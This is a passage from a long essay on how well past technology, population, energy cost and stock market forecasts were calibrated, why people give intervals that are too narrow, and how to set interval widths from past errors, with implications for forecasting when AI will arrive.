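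Kahn and Wiener also came unusually close to stating a probability. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They then listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and said they would accept even-money bets on these, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original 100 forecasts more than an 83% chance, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident, more so than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions. He also considers a gentler reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65–90%, but the 45% of forecasts that came true is below that range too.

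Overconfidence is a more likely explanation for the shortfall than bad luck. If the innovations were unrelated, someone who correctly gave each an 83% chance would essentially never see only 45 of the 100 arrive. But two authors who shared a view of the pace of technology chose the whole list, so the hits and misses were probably correlated. For a shortfall this large to be only two standard deviations, the 100 predictions would have to carry about as much information as four independent ones. That would require an average correlation of about 0.26 between the outcomes of any two predictions, which is high but not impossible.

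This record gives some evidence about how late forecast intervals should end. Kahn and Wiener treated each innovation as having at least an 83% chance of arriving by 2000. Only about 45% of the list had arrived by then, so the late end of their intervals was much too early. Albright counted only what had arrived by 2000, so his scores can't show whether a good late end would have been 2010 or 2100. They also don't help with the early end, because an innovation that arrived in 1969 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999.

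### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) assessed forecasts that named a year. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to 10 years ahead, compared with 14% of longer ones.

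Fye and her co-authors in effect measured how often an interval contained the event. A range of ±30% of the forecast horizon did so less than two times in five at short horizons and one time in seven at long ones, even though the range covers more years as the horizon grows. This is about the most direct evidence on how wide intervals should be that anyone has drawn from old predictions of inventions.

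If the errors followed a bell curve, 38% coverage at ±30% would imply that an 80% interval, one wide enough to cover 80% of events, is about ±78% of the horizon. A forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would then need a range from about 2028 to 2044. For horizons beyond 10 years, the same calculation gives more than ±200%, which puts the early end before the date of the forecast. The errors therefore can't follow a symmetrical bell curve and must stretch much further on the late side. Some of the failures were events that had not happened at all, and if more than 10% of all forecast events never happen, the 80% interval has no late end. The 14% also leaves out the longest forecasts, because Fye and her co-authors treated horizons beyond 20 years as outliers and removed them.

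A report on the forecasting project TechCast gives a much better record. TechCast's forecasters name the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries, and the report gives an average spread of +3/−1 years for forecasts made ten years ahead. Most of the ten-year forecasts in the other study missed a window of about that size. However, TechCast's figure comes from its own annual checks, which apparently rely on expert opinion, and the adoption of a known technology may be easier to date than an invention.

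Fye and her co-authors also compared forecasting methods. They found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while forecasts from quantitative methods had the most accurate dates. Someone forecasting AI might therefore ask experts what is possible and use trends to estimate when it will happen. But the two methods may have been used for different kinds of events. People extrapolate trends where they have data, and those events may be the easiest to date.

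It is less clear whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Fye and her co-authors found that forecasters overestimated the time needed about as often as they underestimated it. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were mostly too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, says futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about dates. These findings may differ because a study that measures timing errors only for events that happened leaves out many of the most premature forecasts.

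### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti found a much higher success rate at longer horizons. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and chose five: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a US Army project, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". A few of the army project's forecasts were for 2025.

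Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in the fields they felt they knew, and each statement received between four and ten grades. A statement counted as fully true if a working system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in military use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The average grade was 0.76 out of 1.

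They contrast this with the 14% that Fye and her co-authors found, but the two figures measure different things. One counts a forecast as a success if the technology existed by 2020, however early it came, while under the 30% rule a 20-year forecast fails if the event comes seven years early.

Their choice of statements may also have raised the score. They left out statements that were too vague to assess, which was unavoidable, and statements they could not check in published sources. They also didn't count important technologies that all five sources had failed to predict, which they call perhaps the study's most profound limitation. Some statements were easy to get right, such as the prediction that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. The list also includes both a prediction of aircraft lasers that could destroy other aircraft and O'Hanlon's prediction that laser weapons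 would not be available on ground or air vehicles. Because these two predictions conflict, they will usually produce about one success whatever happens.

Other choices could have lowered the score. The scientists graded the forecasts by 2018, at least two years before the deadline, so a few forecasts they marked as failures may have come true in time.

Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Sensors scored 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. Albright had found the same pattern, and Fye and her co-authors found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data didn't explain why. The agreement is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters. But transformative AI is defined by its impact, and Kott and Perconti deliberately asked only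 whether a working system existed, because impact is harder to judge and depends on markets and wars.

A statement that something will exist by 2020 gives only the late end of an interval. About three-quarters of these statements came true, so 2020 would have been reasonable as a 75% quantile but too early as a 90% quantile. Nobody can tell which quantile the forecasters intended, because Kott and Perconti rewrote hedged statements as plain predictions. O'Hanlon, for example, had discussed his uncertainty at length, but they had to ignore it.

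A small study found a similar result. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more right only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably did better than chance, though perhaps no better than any well-informed person would have.

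### What is missing from the record

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asked how far a grantmaker could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He examined the studies by Albright, Fye and Kott and their co-authors, and commissioned a follow-up to Fye's. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

One reason past forecasts are hard to score is that their wording is vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". They gave a range of dates, as a modern AI forecaster would, but whether the range contained the outcome depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another forecast from that year gave 1971–1991 for a central data store with "wide access". The internet would satisfy that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands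 of people or billions.

Scoring a precise forecast only as right or wrong discards the size of its error, which is useful for deciding how wide a forecast interval should be. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which would be marked wrong even though it was off by less than 5%.

Forecasters also rarely gave numerical probabilities. Most used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities, so nobody can check these forecasters' calibration.

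Technology forecasts also usually lack a baseline like the naive forecast for population. Nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1967 which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would arrive by 2000. Without such a comparison, a score of 45% could reflect good judgement on hard questions or poor judgement on easy ones. Fye and her co-authors did compare the forecasts they studied with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing.

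He adds that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check their predictions. His own organization's forecasters have calibration training and know the results of earlier research, so they might do better. This is a reason to think the old record may not apply, but it doesn't show that newer long-range intervals are any good.

### Scoring the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He therefore commissioned the research firm Arb to score the predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. He chose them because they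 were famous for their stories, so he was less likely to be picking people who had become famous for lucky predictions.

Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. The table covers the predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as failures.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's success rate | Success rate with ambiguous cases as failures |
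|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He thought Heinlein's record looked really bad. Overall, he thinks getting about half of their detailed, non-obvious predictions right is respectable for people who put in little effort. He also thinks today's AI forecasters work much harder.

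Arb's scorers judged how non-obvious each prediction was by rating its difficulty from 1 to 5, but they did this decades later, knowing what had happened. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, leaving out the ambiguous one. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the writer's dated ones. These scores therefore don't measure whether a writer was good at timing. Only 25 predictions were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. Of those, 11 were correct, 7 were incorrect and 7 were ambiguous.

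The programmer Dan Luu judged forecasters much more harshly in 2022. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and scored their predictions that were clear enough to check and whose dates had passed. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, but Luu got the 7% figure by checking the list of predictions that one of them had cited as evidence.

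Karnofsky and Luu disagree largely because they score predictions by different rules. Luu counts a prediction as false unless it is true as written. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to him, objects that someone who predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and sees it happen in 2011 is wrong in a very different way from someone whose event never happens. This matters for interval width because a range just one year wider would have contained the 2011 event.

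Scorers can get different results even when they start from the same grades. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. The reply to Luu used these grades to recalculate how many predictions were true. Only 3 had an average grade below 1.5, while 6 had a median grade of 1 and 14 had 1 as their most common grade. In a small test, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025) used a language model to score some of Asimov's predictions by roughly Arb's rules. The model gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified.

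Kurzweil's record suggests that timing gets worse with distance. An earlier assessment of his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu also notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was predicting 2029, so the date had slipped by 18 years over a 15-year period.

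A high success rate can also come from choosing easy questions. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Someone who bets this way will rarely predict a big change until it is already likely, so Caplan's record is little evidence of how well he could predict when one will happen.

Karnofsky thinks futurists are worth taking seriously because past forecasters could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, even though he also thinks they were overconfident. He did not ask Arb to record how sure the three writers had been. Even on his favourable reading, a forecaster with a record like Asimov's should give a detailed long-range prediction a chance nearer 50% than 90%. An interval based on treating such a prediction as almost certain to come true on time will be too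 narrow.

### Forecasts of cost

Cost forecasts avoid most of these problems. Their errors can be measured because costs are numbers, and some forecasters publish ranges with stated probabilities. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared two ways of producing such ranges for six energy technologies, checking forecasts from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The first was expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for their own estimates and the uncertainty around them. The second was to fit a simple model to past costs and extend it.

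The models used one of two rules. Wright's law links cost to experience:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies a technology's cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Under a generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production.

If cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, the two rules give the same forecast. They give different forecasts when growth speeds up. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 67% in a decade. If cumulative production starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts a fall of 89%, while extending the old yearly trend still gives 67%. But a forecaster using Wright's law benefits from this only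 if they also predict the boom in production.

*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a study in which models forecast the 2019 costs of energy technologies better than experts did. The study used 90% intervals. The ranges from the four versions of the models were much more likely to contain the actual cost than the experts' ranges were, although some versions did better than others. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

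When Meng and her co-authors used the same two approaches to forecast costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. If the experts' earlier ranges were narrow too, that would help explain why they missed the actual costs more often. But the experts' earlier medians were also further off, so wider ranges alone would not have made their forecasts as good as the models'.

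Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because the whole energy sector changed as many governments adopted supportive policies and markets responded. Even for six unrelated technologies, calibrated 90% intervals would miss at least one outcome 47% of the time. Here one policy shift may have moved several of the costs at once, so counting hits across the six technologies amounts to fewer than six independent tests. The results also cover only one period of at most ten years. The comparison is good evidence that the experts' ranges were worse than the models', but it is only weak evidence about how wide a 30-year range should be.

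If energy forecasters had known that they were too pessimistic about costs, they could have lowered their central estimates instead of widening their ranges. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many cost projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries, so lowering them might help. AI forecasters can't apply the same correction, because a bias in energy cost forecasts doesn't show whether AI forecasts are too early or too late.

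Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws of technology costs on 62 technologies by hindcasting, the kind of test on past data that Raftery's team ran for population. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* uses methods that its team validated in the same way on more than 50 technologies. Its ranges are conditional on how much of each technology people install, so a range for the cost in a particular year should also allow for uncertainty about that amount.

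The choice of model can matter as much as the numbers that go into it. *The structure of technological learning*, published in October 2026, shows this for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. A forecaster has to decide whether experience with one design or in one country lowers costs for the others. Different reasonable answers lead to materially different cost projections, even when the learning rate stays the same. A range from a single model leaves out this uncertainty, so it may be too narrow even if the forecaster has estimated the learning rate well.

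Expert judgement may be the only basis for forecasting a new technology. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the climate research centre CMCC, notes that emerging technologies often have no cost data yet, and that the models assume past rates of change are the best guide to future ones. Experts currently expect geothermal power to depart from its past trend. In 2024, the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035, partly because new drilling methods could open up many more sites.

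Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, compiled 70 years of data and found that geothermal power costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, with a 90% interval from about 3% to 41%. Developers had used up the best sites first, and what they learned at one site often didn't transfer to the next. Even if costs fell by 34% with each doubling, as one study found for solar panels, an 80% reduction would take about four doublings. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt also interviewed 51 experts, and think the new methods could do better than the old ones in some places but are unlikely to reduce costs rapidly worldwide. A forecast range that extends the historical trend would exclude the agency's most optimistic projection, and if costs followed that trend, the agency's experts would be badly wrong.

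## Why people state intervals that are too narrow

The energy experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* gave narrower ranges than the models did, and psychologists have found overly narrow ranges in nearly every group they have tested. In the standard experiment, people estimate a known quantity, such as a city's population, by giving a low and a high value that they are 90% sure it lies between. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) describes an early version run at Harvard. The 90% intervals in these experiments typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time.

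Psychologists could make people's intervals look too narrow by choosing questions with surprising answers. A better test is to ask the same practical question many times, as researchers have done with chief financial officers.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports quarterly surveys of US finance executives from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave an 80% interval, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be below the low end and a 1-in-10 chance that it would be above the high end. Only 36.3% of the 13,346 intervals contained the actual return.

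| Quarters | Return below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calibrated forecasters would expect | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm market, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Option prices implied low volatility | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Option prices implied high volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

About as many returns fell below the intervals as above them, so the main problem was the intervals' width, not general optimism or pessimism. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that. Their central forecasts had no significant relationship with the returns that followed, so they had no special knowledge to justify a narrower interval. They could have given a better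 interval by copying the historical range, which requires no knowledge of the coming year.

The effective sample is much smaller than the number of forecasts, because hundreds of executives forecast the same return each quarter and the one-year periods overlap. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points, about the same as for 38 independent yes-or-no tests. Even so, the hit rate is more than five standard errors below 80%. Other researchers found the same hit rate, 36.3%, for Japanese chief executives between 2000 and 2011, but this evidence is not fully independent because the two countries' markets went through some of the same shocks.

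The executives' overconfidence about the stock market does not seem to come from poor arithmetic. The researchers asked them how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of them were within a year of it. Those who were further off were no more overconfident about the stock market than the rest.

Subject knowledge doesn't reliably help either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for intervals about both the technology industry and the university. On the subject they knew better, people centred their intervals closer to the true values but also made them narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so these intervals contained the true value about as often as those on the less familiar subject.

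Experts were overconfident in their forecasts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared their 75% intervals for four outcomes with what had happened by the end of the year. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' intervals, and people without expertise did worse, even those who were good with numbers. Deaths and infections were much higher than most of the experts had predicted, whereas experts had overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Lowering every forecast after Ebola would therefore have made the COVID-19 forecasts less accurate, but wider intervals would have helped in both cases.

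### Possible causes

One proposed cause is anchoring. People may start from their best guess and move outwards until the value seems unlikely, but stop too soon. The finance executives' intervals fit this description, but any cause of narrow intervals would produce the same pattern. On average, their intervals ended 8.5 points below the expected return and 6 points above it, while the matching historical quantiles lie more than 20 points either side of the average return.

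An experiment by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman suggests that anchoring is at most part of the explanation. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes how they asked for the same interval in two ways. In the first, people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the second, they gave a value that they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, one that they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods leave a 10% chance beyond each end, so they should produce the same interval, but the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and the ranges from separate questions 57%. If anchoring were the whole explanation, splitting the question should make little difference, because people would start from the same best guess each time and move too little from it.

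A more likely reason for the improvement is that separate questions make people think of more possibilities. To name a value that is almost certainly too high, someone has to think about why the answer might be high. Hu and Simmons (2019) cite earlier experiments in which researchers reduced overconfidence simply by telling people to consider alternatives or things they might not know.

Some simple mathematics shows how much harm it can do to consider too few scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks of n scenarios and reports the range from the lowest to the highest. Suppose also that the scenarios and the real outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 values is then equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest. The outcome is therefore outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1), and the coverage is

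(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Three scenarios give 50% coverage. A forecaster would need 9 for an 80% interval and 19 for a 90% interval. Coverage is lower than the formula implies if the scenarios resemble each other, as they usually will when one person thinks of them all.

Scenarios often resemble each other because they share a model of how the world works. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues distinguish chance in the outcome from gaps in the forecaster's own knowledge. Most people see a coin toss as uncertain in the first way, because they treat it as one of many similar tosses. Someone extrapolating battery costs can measure how much past costs have scattered around the trend and include that in the interval. But the interval will still be too narrow if they ignore the possibility that a new subsidy or trade war will change the trend.

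In a 2021 pilot study, researchers tested a remedy for narrow intervals by briefing some forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future, and giving others no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider intervals, which is evidence that people leave out such factors unless reminded. Nobody has yet shown that the wider intervals were better calibrated, which would require comparing them with the outcomes. A briefing could make people widen every interval, including those already wide enough.

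Audiences may also encourage narrow intervals. Someone who asks when a product will be ready doesn't want to hear a range of several decades, even if that range is calibrated. Forecasters may learn to give a range people can use, even though it will be wrong more often. Listeners also reward confidence in other settings. In one experiment, psychologists staged a theft and found that mock jurors were more likely to believe confident eyewitnesses, although the witnesses' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

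Other experimenters tested this explanation by paying people for accuracy and asking them about frequencies instead of probabilities. Together, these changes reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. The experimenters concluded that people dislike giving wide intervals because they are balancing accuracy against being informative. That is plausible, since money should have little effect on people who can't judge their own uncertainty at all. But the 65% reduction combines the effects of payment and the changed question, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from trying to be informative to an audience.

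### Asking for a probability instead of a range

A researcher can give forecasters a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of giving them a probability and asking for the range. For transformative AI, that means asking for the chance that it arrives by 2040 rather than the date by which it has a 90% chance of arriving.

The scenario calculation shows why asking for the probability of arrival by a given date can work better than asking for a range. Suppose the true chance of arrival by 2040 is 70%, and many forecasters each imagine four scenarios drawn from the true distribution. Some will have two scenarios with arrival by 2040 and others will have four, but the share will average 70%. If they instead report the range between their earliest and latest scenarios, it will contain the outcome only 60% of the time, though they may well call it a 90% interval. This happens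 because a small sample gives the right proportion on average but rarely includes the extremes. Individual probabilities will still be rough, and a forecaster whose four scenarios all arrive by 2040 may wrongly conclude that arrival by then is certain.

This advantage depends on someone else choosing the range. Forecasters who choose their own tend to pick one that fits the scenarios they have imagined, and then overestimate how likely it is to contain the outcome. One method gets part of the benefit by asking experts for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, without specifying a probability. The experts then rate their confidence in their own range. According to a study quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% intervals produced this way contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The researchers called this a substantial improvement over earlier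 studies, but those studies used different experts and questions.

Another method has people divide a total probability of 100% among fixed ranges that cover every possible answer. In a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran used this method and calculated a 90% interval from each person's probabilities. These intervals contained the answer significantly more often than when the same people gave 90% intervals, or the 5% and 95% quantiles, directly.

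For AI timelines, the periods might be before 2030, 2030–2034, 2035–2049, 2050–2099, and 2100 or later, with "never" included in the last. Anyone who gives the last period a 15% chance has a 90% quantile after 2099, which contradicts an 80% interval that ends in 2060. People who start with a range may never notice the contradiction.

The choice of periods can influence the answer, though. Someone with no idea might give each of the five periods 20%, which would imply a 60% chance of arrival before 2050 only because three of the periods end before then. Haran varied the overall range and the number of intervals in a second experiment, and the method still did better than the alternatives. But wider intervals alone could explain a higher hit rate, so a fair comparison should also use a proper scoring rule. Researchers who survey AI experts would do well to ask some for dates and others for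 probabilities, and compare the answers.

### Longer horizons

Most of these experiments concern facts or events within about a year. Forecasters of transformative AI look decades ahead, and Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) note that few researchers have studied how overconfidence develops over long periods. Much of the large-scale evidence comes from forecasts of whether an event will happen, which don't include intervals. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which examines overconfidence in about 2,000 national security officials, cites nearly a million forecasts of world politics by members of the public in the Good Judgment Project. These forecasts also tended to be overconfident.

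Two public websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, have some forecasts that look further ahead. The table covers 47,548 predictions on PredictionBook. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The last column shows how far the predictions should have moved towards 50% to get the best score. At 10%, a forecast of 80% should have been 77%.

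| Time until the answer was known | Predictions | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 10.4% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 8.2% |

Forecasts for more than five years ahead had the best scores and the least overconfidence, but this doesn't mean the distant future is easier to predict, because people asked different questions at different horizons. Forecasters gave high probabilities less often on the long-range questions, and it is easy to score well by giving low probabilities to things that rarely happen.

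The calibration data are more worrying because they show that the further ahead people looked, the more they overestimated how often things would happen. A correction fitted to half of the predictions by regular users lowers a 70% forecast to 64% when the answer is less than a year away, and to 49% when it is more than five years away. The correction is rough, because forecasts in the other half were still not especially well calibrated after it was applied. On Metaculus, the crowd's combined forecasts were somewhat underconfident overall, but they also overestimated how often things would happen as the horizon grew.

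If people make the same mistake when they forecast whether AI will pass some milestone by 2035, their dates are too early, and they should move the whole distribution later rather than widen it equally on both sides. Kahn and Wiener made a similar mistake when they forecast innovations for 2000. But the websites' users chose the questions, and they may have preferred exciting events that were unlikely to happen. Events such as the pandemic can also affect many forecasts at once, so the 1,369 long-range predictions are not independent tests.

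The finance executives also forecast average stock returns over ten years, and these intervals were closer to the right width than their one-year intervals. The average ten-year interval was 9.4 percentage points wide, about three-quarters of the historical range of 12.4 points. The average one-year interval was only about a third as wide as the historical range for one-year returns. The executives seem to have allowed for their uncertainty about the long-run average, since they gave wider ten-year intervals when they disagreed more about that average. The historical ten-year range is uncertain, because the years 1950–2011 contain only about six separate decades.

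The technology forecasts that Fye studied had a lower hit rate at longer horizons, but the UN's variants for world population had a higher one, so these results don't establish that calibration always gets worse with distance. Whether it does depends on how quickly forecasters widen their ranges compared with how quickly their errors grow.

Long horizons also deprive forecasters of feedback. Experienced bridge players and weather forecasters, whose temperature ranges Murphy and Winkler studied in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (1975), are among the few people known for excellent calibration. Both groups soon find out whether they were right. Feedback once a year seems to help less. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance executives through 14,800 forecasts. The executives widened their intervals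 considerably after a miss, but the intervals were still far too narrow overall.

Practice on short-range questions might make up for the lack of feedback on long-range ones. On PredictionBook, users with more than 100 predictions had an overconfidence score of 5.6%, against 47.8% for users who made only one. But this may be because good forecasters are more likely to keep going. Users with more than 100 predictions were no less overconfident in their last 50 than in their first 50, although their later questions may have been harder.

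### Intervals stated by language models

Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions taken from news articles. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026. The share of answers that fell inside the intervals ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, a shortfall of at least 10.9 percentage points is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

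The models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. In a separate test of three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further below the requested probability as that probability rose. Letting a model reason for longer usually helped. Coverage for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

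Ranking the models by coverage alone would also have been misleading. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the correct answer slightly less often than those of the newer GPT-5.4, 74.6% against 75.3%, but its interval score was clearly better because its intervals were tighter around plausible values. Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the score on a logarithmic scale so that questions with very large answers would not dominate the average.

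Users should specify the probability they want an interval to have. When the researchers left it out, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. The lower coverage isn't in itself overconfidence, because a range without a stated probability doesn't specify how often it should contain the true value. But models often give such ranges unprompted. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 added a "plausible range", which a reader could easily mistake for a 90% interval.

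Some of the questions may have been too easy to count as forecasts. One asked for the confirmed deaths in a June 2025 Air India crash, and another for a climate finance pledge governments had agreed in 2024. Coverage could therefore be lower on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. But newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since the test may have improved. All the answers arrived within five months of the last article in the collection, so the test can't show how wide a language model's interval should be for an event that may be decades away.

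## Setting the width of an interval from past errors

Forecasters who judge their own uncertainty badly can instead use an empirical prediction interval, whose width is set by the errors of earlier forecasts from the same source. The width doesn't depend on how confident the forecaster feels about the new forecast. Kaack and colleagues trace the method to a 1971 paper by Williams and Goodman. The US National Hurricane Center uses it to draw the cone around a storm's likely track.

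The method has five steps:

1. Collect the source's old forecasts for dates that have now passed.
2. Calculate how far each forecast was from the outcome, usually as a percentage.
3. Group the errors by horizon, so that all the ten-year forecasts are together.
4. Find the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors in each group.
5. Apply those two errors to the new forecast for the same horizon.

Suppose 10% of an agency's past ten-year forecasts were at least 20% too low, and another 10% were at least 25% too high. Its new ten-year forecast is 100. If that is 25% too high, the outcome will be 100/1.25, or 80. If it is 20% too low, the outcome will be 100/0.8, or 125. The 80% interval is therefore 80 to 125. Kaack and colleagues measure errors in price forecasts by the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, which treats a price twice the forecast and a price half the forecast as errors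 of the same size.

The main difficulty is that long-range forecasters have few past errors. A 95% interval that runs from the smallest to the largest past error needs 39 errors, by the same formula the previous section used for imagined scenarios. Long-range errors also overlap, since two 12-year forecasts made a year apart share 11 years of surprises. Forecasters therefore often assume that the errors follow a bell curve, so that they only need to estimate its standard deviation.

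### US energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* with a central projection, called the reference case, and several alternative scenarios. Kaack and colleagues took 18 quantities from it, including the oil price, coal production and electricity sales. They set the width of their intervals from data for 1985–2002 and tested them on the Outlooks of 2003–2014, apart from 2009. They used the continuous ranked probability score to compare four ways of building a distribution.

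| Distribution around the projection | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on the projection, with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Bell curve centred on the projection, with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Past errors, unshifted | 2 |

The simple bell curve based on past errors was best or second best for 14 of the 18 quantities. The bell curve based on past changes often scored nearly as well, and a forecaster with no track record can use it because it needs only the quantity's history.

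These intervals can be very wide. An 80% interval for the oil price ten years ahead, based on all the errors up to 2016, runs from the projection divided by 3.4 to 3.4 times the projection. US petroleum consumption is much easier to forecast, and its ten-year interval runs from about 14% below the projection to 20% above it.

The errors also grew with the horizon at different rates. If each year added an independent error of the same typical size, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the horizon, making it 3.2 times as large at ten years as at one. It was 3.2 times as large for natural gas production, but six times as large for petroleum consumption. Scaling up the one-year errors in petroleum consumption by the square root of the horizon would therefore give a ten-year interval about half as wide as it should be.

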